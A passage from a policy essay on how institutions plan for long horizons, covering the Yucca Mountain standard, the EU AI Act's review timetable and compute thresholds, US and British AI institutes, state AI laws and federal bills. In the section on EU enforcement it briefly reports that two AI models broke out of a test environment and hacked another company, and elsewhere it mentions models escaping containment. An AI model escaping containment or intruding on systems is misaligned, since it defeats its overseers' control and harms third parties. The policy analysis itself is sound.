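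The rule also needs the Academy's qualification that the horizon should extend only as far as the evidence supports. The rock at Yucca Mountain changes slowly enough that scientists can make rough estimates very far into the future. Where scientists cannot tell when the greatest harm will come, the rule gives little guidance on how many years to choose. With the Academy's qualification, the rule holds up fairly well against the objection about precision. EPA finally set a strict limit for the period it can model best and a looser one after that to catch delayed disasters. This seems better than a single limit for a million years or no limit after 10,000.

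### A million-year standard without a repository

The Energy Department applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence in June 2008. The commission accepted the application for review and in 2009 extended its own rules to a million years. But the project was already losing political support. Nevada had opposed it for years, and Congress had overridden the state's formal objection in 2002. By 2009 the project's opponents included President Barack Obama and the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid of Nevada. In 2010 the administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress soon stopped funding the work.

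The court case may have contributed, because it left the project without a complete radiation standard for more than four years while it still had support in Washington. But Nevada would probably have kept fighting under any standard.

The government had spent nearly $15 billion on the site, according to the blog Bureaucracy Times (*Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn't*, 2026). Commercial waste remains in storage at 80 sites, 26 of which no longer have an operating reactor, and the government has paid $12.2 billion in court judgments (Larson, *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, 2026). Even if Yucca Mountain opened, it would be too small for the national total, which is now more than 95,000 metric tons (Patteson, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*, 2026).

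Yucca Mountain is still the only permanent repository site designated in US law. Nevada's Democratic senators introduced a bill in August to rule it out permanently (Portuondo 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*). By October, Nevada Democrats in the House had revived their own repeal effort (Boger 2026, *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes*).

The standard for Yucca Mountain covered a longer period than any other plan or projection discussed here, but the project still needed money from Congress every year and faced opposition from Nevada, which never agreed to host it. *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) reports that the Trump administration now wants to store waste in states that volunteer and has chosen five candidates. Seeking volunteers addresses consent more directly than a longer safety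 standard could, although a state's next governor may be less willing.

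## The EU AI Act: oversight with review dates written into law

The European Union expected its rules on AI to need regular changes, so it wrote review dates into the AI Act, whereas EPA tried to write a standard for Yucca Mountain that would hold for a million years. The Act bans some practices and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It also puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

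The Act relies on reviews to keep up with AI. It has no sunset clause and sets no planning horizon, since it doesn't require anyone to project what AI will be able to do in 5 or 20 years.

### The timetable

The rules take effect in stages, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
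| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The review dates are in *Article 112* of the Act, except for those on the code of practice:

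| Subject of the review | First due | Review interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | August 2025 | 1 year |
| High-risk fields, transparency rules and supervision | August 2028 | 4 years |
| The AI Office's powers and resources | August 2028 | Once only |
| The whole Act | August 2029 | 4 years |
| Enforcement, and whether the EU needs a separate agency | August 2031 | Once only |
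| Code of practice for general-purpose models | No date | "Regularly" |

In the yearly review, the Commission must tell the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, whether the two lists need changing. The review is weaker than it looks because the Commission doesn't have to propose a change. The 2028 review of the AI Office has a different weakness, because the Commission will be judging whether its own department has enough power and money.

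The code of practice explains how companies can meet their duties for general-purpose models, and most of the relevant companies have signed it. It probably needs the most frequent updates because it deals with the most advanced models, but the Act sets no fixed review interval for it.

### Which parts can change quickly?

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the Act as "easy and quick to adapt". Some parts are much easier to change than others:

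| Action | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the existing threshold to a new model | Provider must notify the Commission | Within 2 weeks |
| Designate a single model | Commission | No set time |
| Issue an alert about a model | Majority of the scientific panel | No deadline for the Commission to act on it |
| Change the threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, then usually 3 to 6 months |
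| Amend the Act itself | Parliament and the Council | About 8 months for the 2026 amendments |

The threshold in the table determines which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk". Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Some US state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but it can't test what a model can do until the model exists.

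Article 52 gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after the company learns that it will. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the extra duties apply.

The threshold is weak because operations are only a proxy for capability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that undermine it: more efficient training, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) and reinforcement learning (improving a model by rewarding good results).

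Suppose better methods halve the operations needed for a given capability every six months. A company that needed 10^25 operations to build a model could build an equally capable one a year later with 2.5 × 10^24, well below the threshold. If the Commission then took six months to draft a lower threshold, and Parliament and the Council took another six months to consider it, a figure that was right when drafting began would be four times too high by the time it took effect.

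Cheaper hardware creates the opposite problem. As companies use more computation, ordinary models pass 10^25 and the threshold stops identifying the most advanced ones. If the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the Commission should lower the threshold as methods improve, but if the aim is to cover only the leading models, it should probably raise it. Article 51 mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. In an early explanation of the rules, the Commission wrote that updates should ensure that the threshold continues to "single out the most advanced models", which suggests the second aim. Two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10^25.

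The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which alters specified details of a law without new legislation. Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can use the same procedure to amend the list of high-risk uses, but changing the list of banned practices requires a new law.

The Commission's power to adopt most of these delegated acts lasts five years, until August 2029. It then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end, which is roughly the reverse of a sunset clause. The deadline for objecting is therefore about May 2029, three months before the first evaluation of the whole Act is due. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time.

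Designation is a better tool for a single dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can base it on evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of users or the model's access to tools. The company can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. These limits protect the Commission from repeated requests, but the company may have replaced the model by the time it can ask.

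### Sixty scientists, ten months late

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk or should be classified as posing systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority, or 31 members if all 60 posts are filled. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request safety measures. One third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company, but the AI Office can refuse the request.

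The Commission has no duty to respond to an alert from the panel. *Article 90* says only that it "may" act, and Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) sets no deadline for an answer. National authorities now have a stronger right. If one asks the AI Office to act against a company whose AI systems the Office supervises, the Office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't. Extending that rule to the panel's alerts would be simple, but four months is a long time to wait for an answer about a dangerous model.

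The panel also started late. The Commission was supposed to have it in place by 2 August 2025, but applications stayed open until mid-September and the experts were not appointed until 1 June 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own enforcement powers began. The panel had no members for the first ten months of that year, so it could not send any alerts.

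### Postponing the high-risk rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk AI as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. Under its proposal, the availability of technical standards and other support would have triggered the start of the rules, with a final deadline that limited the delay to 16 months. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which delayed the rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

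The fixed dates are easier to plan for than a trigger tied to the standards, and harder for companies to manipulate. The Commission calls these standards "industry-driven", so with a trigger, the companies facing the new duties might have had some influence over when those duties began. However, a trigger could have started the rules sooner if the standards had arrived early.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons for the delay. The standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking AI systems. As a result, complying would have cost companies more than expected. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original rules would have applied. The law firm Garrigues' summary, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*,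 describes the timing as "at the very last minute". Until the law came into force, companies had to prepare for a deadline they expected to be postponed.

One could reply that public authorities caused part of the problem. Governments should have named their authorities and contact points by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their contact points by March 2026 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A job applicant rejected by a biased system did not cause these delays but has to wait another 16 months for protection.

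By the summer of 2026, postponement was probably still the better choice. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, and many countries might have had nobody ready to check it. But postponing the deadline is close to the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. A company that spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 gained little, while one that waited saved money. More companies may therefore put off preparing for the next deadline, which would strengthen the case for another delay.

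The postponement also has a permanent effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private employer's hiring system first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the old timetable, but the provider can now keep selling the same design indefinitely without complying.

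The Act's other main provisions started on time: the bans, the duties for general-purpose models and the Commission's enforcement powers. These rules needed much less preparation by national authorities and standards bodies, and the code of practice gave providers of general-purpose models something to follow in the meantime. A date in law seems more reliable when few other bodies have to finish their work first. Where a date depends on standards, legislators could make it firmer by setting an earlier deadline for the standards and deciding in advance what companies must do if the standards are late.

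### Reviews with little to review

Parliament and the Council moved the high-risk rules but left the reviews where they were. The evaluations will therefore have much less experience to draw on:

| | Experience before the August 2028 reviews | Experience before the August 2029 review |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, old timetable | 24 months | 36 months |
| High-risk uses, new timetable | 8 months | 20 months |
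| AI in products, old timetable | 12 months | 24 months |
| AI in products, new timetable | None | 12 months |

The 2028 reviews are due the day the rules for AI in products begin to apply. The Commission will still have evidence about general-purpose models by then, so postponing every review would be a mistake. It could publish an additional review of the high-risk rules in 2030 instead of waiting for the next full evaluation in 2033.

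The EU can change the Act without waiting for a scheduled review, as it did with the omnibus, which the Commission proposed almost three years before the first four-yearly evaluations. Parliament and the Council used the omnibus to add bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

### An office inside the Commission

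The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, describes it as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the Office legally means the Commission. This should make the powers durable, because closing the Office would not remove them, but it gives the Office little independence. The Commission has to decide whether a popular model is too dangerous to sell, while also wanting to promote AI in Europe and having committed itself to "innovation-friendly" implementation of the Act.

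The Office is also small for its job. The unit responsible for the new powers over advanced models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but specifies no amount and leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process. It also gives the Office more work, which now includes supervising many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

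For these systems, the Office can inspect a company's premises and recover the cost of an investigation from a company that breaks the rules. It can recover that money only after finding a violation, so it still needs a budget to hire investigators. Fines go to the EU's general budget.

### Four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to general-purpose models, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

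The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where discussions are not enough. Defenders of the Welsh commissioner similarly argue for coaching over court action, but the Commission has much stronger powers to use if discussions fail.

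An incident in July showed that the EU might learn little from cooperation alone. Two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

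Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The whistleblower channel may be especially useful because employees can report problems that their company might leave out of its answers.

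In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told companies to get their advanced models under control and warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced". That was an exaggeration, because the high-risk rules were still more than a year away. Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to the law firm Arendt, and by then many of those models may no longer be in use.

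The Office has mostly asked questions and issued warnings so far, and it does not seem to have used its strongest powers. Four months is too short to call that a failure, especially since an investigation that leads to a recall would have to survive a challenge in court. A better early test will be whether the Office evaluates a leading model itself instead of relying on the company's answers.

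## AI oversight in the United States and Britain: institutes, state laws and federal bills

The EU's AI Office can restrict or recall a model. The American and British governments each have a body that tests advanced AI, but only with the companies' permission, and no law established either body. The binding American rules come from the states, mainly California and New York, and Congress has argued since 2025 about whether to override them and for how long.

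### Two institutes with new names

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave a taskforce £100 million to study the most advanced AI models. That November the taskforce became Britain's AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of the same name inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American institute test their models before release. NIST also lists a joint pre-release test with the British institute.

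Both institutes soon came under new governments. Labour took office in Britain in July 2024. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and on his first day revoked the executive order that had set much of the American institute's early work. Both governments kept their institutes but changed their names and purposes.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflects a focus on national security and crime. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* presented the change as a sign that ministers now cared more about growth than ethics. That June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name has since changed again to match Trump's preferred term for AI, "super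 intelligence", and its website is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (NIST). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST |
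| Founding law | None | None |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million (2025) | $10 million to $15 million |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The American institute's budget is uncertain. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts it at $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the previous two years. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little for the work the government expects. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff.

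### Why they survived, and what they gave up

Ministers could have closed either institute as easily as they closed Britain's infrastructure commission. But the institutes were cheap, and they drew little opposition because they could not stop anyone from releasing a model. Companies also benefited from having one office to deal with. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, described the American institute as industry's main contact in the government.

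The lack of a statute may even have helped the institutes survive. A government that dislikes a body with a purpose fixed in law has to tolerate it, change the law or find a way around it. The Labour government and the Trump administration could each give their institute new work without asking the legislature, and both had a use for people who can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons. The American institute also assesses Chinese models, which suits an administration that sees AI as a race with China.

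In return, the institutes gave up control over what they study. The British institute's new focus left out bias and freedom of speech. The American institute must now concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This gives it a short planning horizon, because nobody can demonstrate a risk from a model that doesn't exist yet. Its mandate, published by NIST, also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That is an odd job for a testing body, because foreign regulators could need its findings.

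The American institute may also have lost some of its freedom to publish. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the institute had been told to stop publishing its test results for frontier models. The institute did publish an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. If the reports were right and the ban covered only American models, the public would learn only about the risks of foreign models, which it uses least.

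Other agencies now work in the same field. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. According to Senator Budd's letter, the order gave tasks to the Treasury secretary and the head of the National Security Agency, among others. A president can move work between agencies like this when no law assigns it to a particular one.

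The institutes have therefore lasted, at least in name and budget. Their effectiveness is harder to judge because a company may fix a problem after a private test without disclosing it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, writes that the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, which makes the report due around 1 February 2027.

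The force will also coordinate federal work on AI and consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). A week earlier, Trump said AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves.

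Unlike a small office inside NIST, a group this senior could quickly settle which agency does what. But it is a poor substitute for an oversight body, because its members run the departments whose work they would have to criticise, and one president created it and can end it. The 120 days are its only publicly known deadline, and nothing yet obliges the government to act on the report.

### California's and New York's dates

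California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Lawmakers there agreed to bring it close to the Californian law, but some of the dates differ:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Company reviews its safety framework | Every year | Every year |
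| Company reports a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| State publishes a report | Every year from 2027 | Every year |
| Sunset clause | None | None |

Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. In California they must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of such models, normally every three months. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, the deadline for reporting it falls from 15 days to 24 hours.

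Fifteen days is a long time for an AI incident, since a model that has escaped its test environment could do a lot of damage within hours. New York's shorter deadline will probably become the standard in practice, because a company that operates in both states can comply with both laws by meeting it and has little reason to prepare two reports. This weakens the common complaint from supporters of a single federal rule about a patchwork of state laws, though the complaint will carry more weight if states start to demand different things. Illinois has already gone further with SB 315, which, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, differs from the other two laws mainly in its independent audits.

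California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department can't change them itself, so an outdated definition stays in force until the legislature acts. Even so, a yearly review of the definitions suits AI better than the EU's four-year review of the whole Act.

### Counting to 10^26

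Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Whether the laws cover those models depends on what counts as training. Companies first train a model to predict text and then improve it with further methods, such as reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 adds up the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification by the developer. New York aligned its definition with California's.

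If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations on the first stage and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If it later adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the improved model. So a company can't avoid the law by moving computation from the first stage to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's figures seem to be based on much the same method. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the figures include the later stages of training. So most of this year's Claude models probably fall below the threshold under the states' own counting method.

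Anthropic may still be covered by the laws. A reply to that post points out that Kaplan was describing most of the models, and that the largest ones may well have used more than 10^26 operations. One such model makes a company a frontier developer, which then needs a framework. But a company must publish a report only for models above the threshold, so it can legally release a very capable model below it without one. A competitor that reached the frontier without ever passing 10^26 operations would have no duties under these laws.

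Distillation widens the gap. A company could train a huge model for internal use, then use far less computation to train a second model to imitate it. The huge model would bring the company under the law, but the definition does not mention operations spent on training the model being imitated, so the version the public uses might need no report.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would close much of this gap with few drawbacks. The $500 million revenue test already spares small companies most of the duties, which largely answers the usual objection that a low threshold would burden them. California's reviewers could recommend the change in their first report.

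### Ten years, five years, none

Congress nearly blocked both state laws before they were enacted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a 10-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The ban was as long as the bill's budget window. Senators rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money to get it past the Senate's Byrd rule against unrelated provisions.

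Supporters of the 10-year ban on state AI laws argued that start-ups could not follow 50 sets of rules and that Congress needed time to write a national law. Critics replied that Congress had not written one and that the ban gave it no reason to hurry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the ban too blunt for a technology changing so fast.

At the end of June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the ban from ten years to five and add exceptions, such as for child safety. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Shortening it had not helped, probably because its length was never the main objection. With no federal rules to replace the state ones, even the shorter ban would have left almost no rules in place for five years.

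After the vote, Republicans tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the yearly defence bill in late 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. These were all attempts at pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal duties for AI companies in exchange for pre-empting state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. Their 269-page discussion draft would also have written the American testing institute into law, with a director chosen by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some Republicans objected to federal pre-emption in principle. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing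 the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the Texas conservative Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter".

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It is the main AI safety bill before Congress, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in a House committee in September. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would be chosen by the commerce secretary and have the power to write rules. The sponsors' outline, *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), does not mention the testing institute.

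The bill also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and has three levels of duties:

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI | Safety framework; yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI | Continuous assessment by a licensed evaluator |

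The financial tests cover the previous three years. To reach each level, a company must also meet the criteria for the one before it, so a company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every model below 10^26 would have no obligations. The bill would cover such a company if Congress made the spending test an alternative to the 10^26 threshold instead of an additional requirement.

Many of the timelines in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) suit AI well. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the first rules and then have to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year. The bill also contains a useful trigger that would require an evaluator to lose its licence if technology has made its methods obsolete.

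The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a present or impending risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. These limits would protect a company from an official who wanted to keep its model off the market indefinitely. If a real danger lasted for a year, the secretary could keep the order in place by proving the danger several times.

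The review of the threshold is badly designed. The under secretary must reconsider the threshold at least every two years, taking into account that training methods become more efficient, but can only raise it. More efficient methods are usually a reason to lower it. If the operations needed for training halve every six months, as in the EU example, a model that takes 10^26 operations at one review will take about 6 × 10^24 two years later. Kaplan's statement suggests that the threshold may already be too high, and under this bill only Congress could lower it.

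Supporters like the bill's flexibility. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for licensing expert evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes this kind of independent checking, adds that evaluators can compete to improve their methods and that the government can revoke the licence of any evaluator whose work fails. Scott Peters, the bill's co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Representative Obernolte that "the window to get AI policy right is closing".

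The main criticism is about timing. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out that the bill overrides state laws immediately, although a market of independent evaluators will take years to build. The deadlines in the text support this:

| What happens | When |
|---|---|
| Pre-emption begins | Immediately |
| Rules on frameworks and on licences for evaluators | Within 180 days |
| First safety frameworks and audits due | After one year |

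A company might have no legal duty to publish a framework in California or anywhere else for up to a year. Congress could prevent this by starting pre-emption on the day the federal duties begin.

ARI also objects that pre-emption would now be permanent. The new clause drops the June draft's three-year limit, perhaps because it covers less. It would leave states free to protect children and to regulate how people use AI, though ARI fears that courts might read it more broadly. A narrower clause makes a longer term easier to accept, but this one covers the subject on which Congress is most likely to fall behind, and a state that saw a new kind of catastrophic risk in 2032 could do nothing about it.

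### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a federal licence | Certify themselves |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Commerce secretary issues an order, which the company can challenge | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
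| Updating the standards | Under secretary, by regulation | Congress only |
| State laws on catastrophic risk | Overridden | Overridden |

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensed evaluators would face some of the same pressure, but they could lose their licence for giving in to it.

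Anthropic has a reasonable argument for involving a court. A government can abuse a power to block models, and Hashim thinks the draft reflects the company's own experience as a target of the Trump administration. However, the draft would require the court to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. It would also leave a model that poses an imminent risk in use during the court case, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards.

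The draft's worst feature is its rigidity. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as safe, and with the state laws gone, any stronger rule would need an act of Congress. Amodei's objection to the 2025 ban applies fairly well to his company's own bill. The draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some places, and Hashim credits its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

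Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft only put existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wants in law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and objects that a company that circulates a weak bill has shown what it would accept. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

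### What should expire?

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require companies to put their most advanced systems through an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year of the law's passage, so the senators seem to have meant the programme as a trial.

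Seven years is a long trial period for a field that changes within months, and the sunset clause applies to compulsory testing, the part that protects the public. If Congress were deadlocked in year seven, the testing requirement would lapse, so a company that disliked it would only have to prevent a vote to renew it. A sunset clause on pre-emption would have the opposite effect, because deadlock would return power to the states.

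If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027 with the June draft's three-year limit, the Act's protection from state laws would end in 2030, but its federal duties would continue. Companies that want one national rule would have to ask Congress to renew that protection, and Congress could require a lower threshold or better evaluators in return.

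## Why some bodies last and others are abolished

The eight cases outside AI have little in common except their concern with the distant future:

| Body or rule | Planning horizon | Legal basis | Who appoints | Who pays | Strongest power | Years | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner | None set | Statute | Speaker | Parliament | Asking for time, which delayed bills | 2001–2006 | Post left empty |
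| Hungary's commissioner | None set | Constitution and statute | Parliament, by two thirds | State budget | Taking polluters to court | 2008–2011 | Merged into a larger office |
| Wales's commissioner | 10 to 25 years | Statute | Ministers | Ministers | Reviews that public bodies must follow or give reasons | Since 2016 | Survives |
| CBO | 10, 30 and 75 years | Statute | Leaders of Congress | Congress | Estimates used in Senate voting rules | Since 1974 | Survives |
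| OBR | 5 and 50 years | Statute | Treasury, with MPs' consent | Treasury | Official forecasts | Since 2010 | Survives |
| National Infrastructure Commission | 30 years | Charter | Treasury | Treasury | Advice that ministers had to answer | 2015–2025 | Merged into a government unit |
| Dutch Delta Programme | To 2100 and beyond | Statute | Government | Its own fund | Yearly proposals that the cabinet answers | Since 2010 | Survives |
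| Yucca Mountain standard | 10,000, then 1 million years | Regulation | – | – | Can stop a licence | Since 2001 | Rewritten in 2008; no repository |

The Yucca Mountain standard is a rule, not an organisation, so it offers little evidence about why organisations last. Three of the other seven have ended, each within two years of a change of government. The four survivors have also been through changes of government, so a new government makes abolition possible, but something else determines whether it happens.

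### Twenty-five bodies for future generations

Seven cases are too few to settle this, so it helps to look at a wider search. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, went through the 84 countries and territories that the organisation Freedom House rated as free in 2022. The search covered public bodies that have regular access to government or parliament and speak for future people across all policy areas, which rules out budget offices. Rose found 25 in 17 countries, and 16 still existed:

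| Type | Who the members are | Found | Still existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guardian | Experts with no political office | 9 | 4 |
| Internal advisory or coordinating body | Members of parliament or officials | 6 | 4 |
| Stakeholder council | Businesses, unions, campaigners, scientists and usually government | 10 | 8 |

Guardians have the most formal power on average and the lowest survival rate. Stakeholder councils may last because so many organised groups have a seat on them.

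In *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, Rose (2024) compared eight of the nine guardians, leaving out a Welsh post that was meant to be temporary. The four that had survived were the Welsh commissioner, Hungary's present deputy commissioner, Canada's environment commissioner and Malta's Guardian of Future Generations. The four that no longer existed were the Israeli and Hungarian commissioners, Britain's Sustainable Development Commission (2000–2011) and a French council that lasted from 1993 to 1995.

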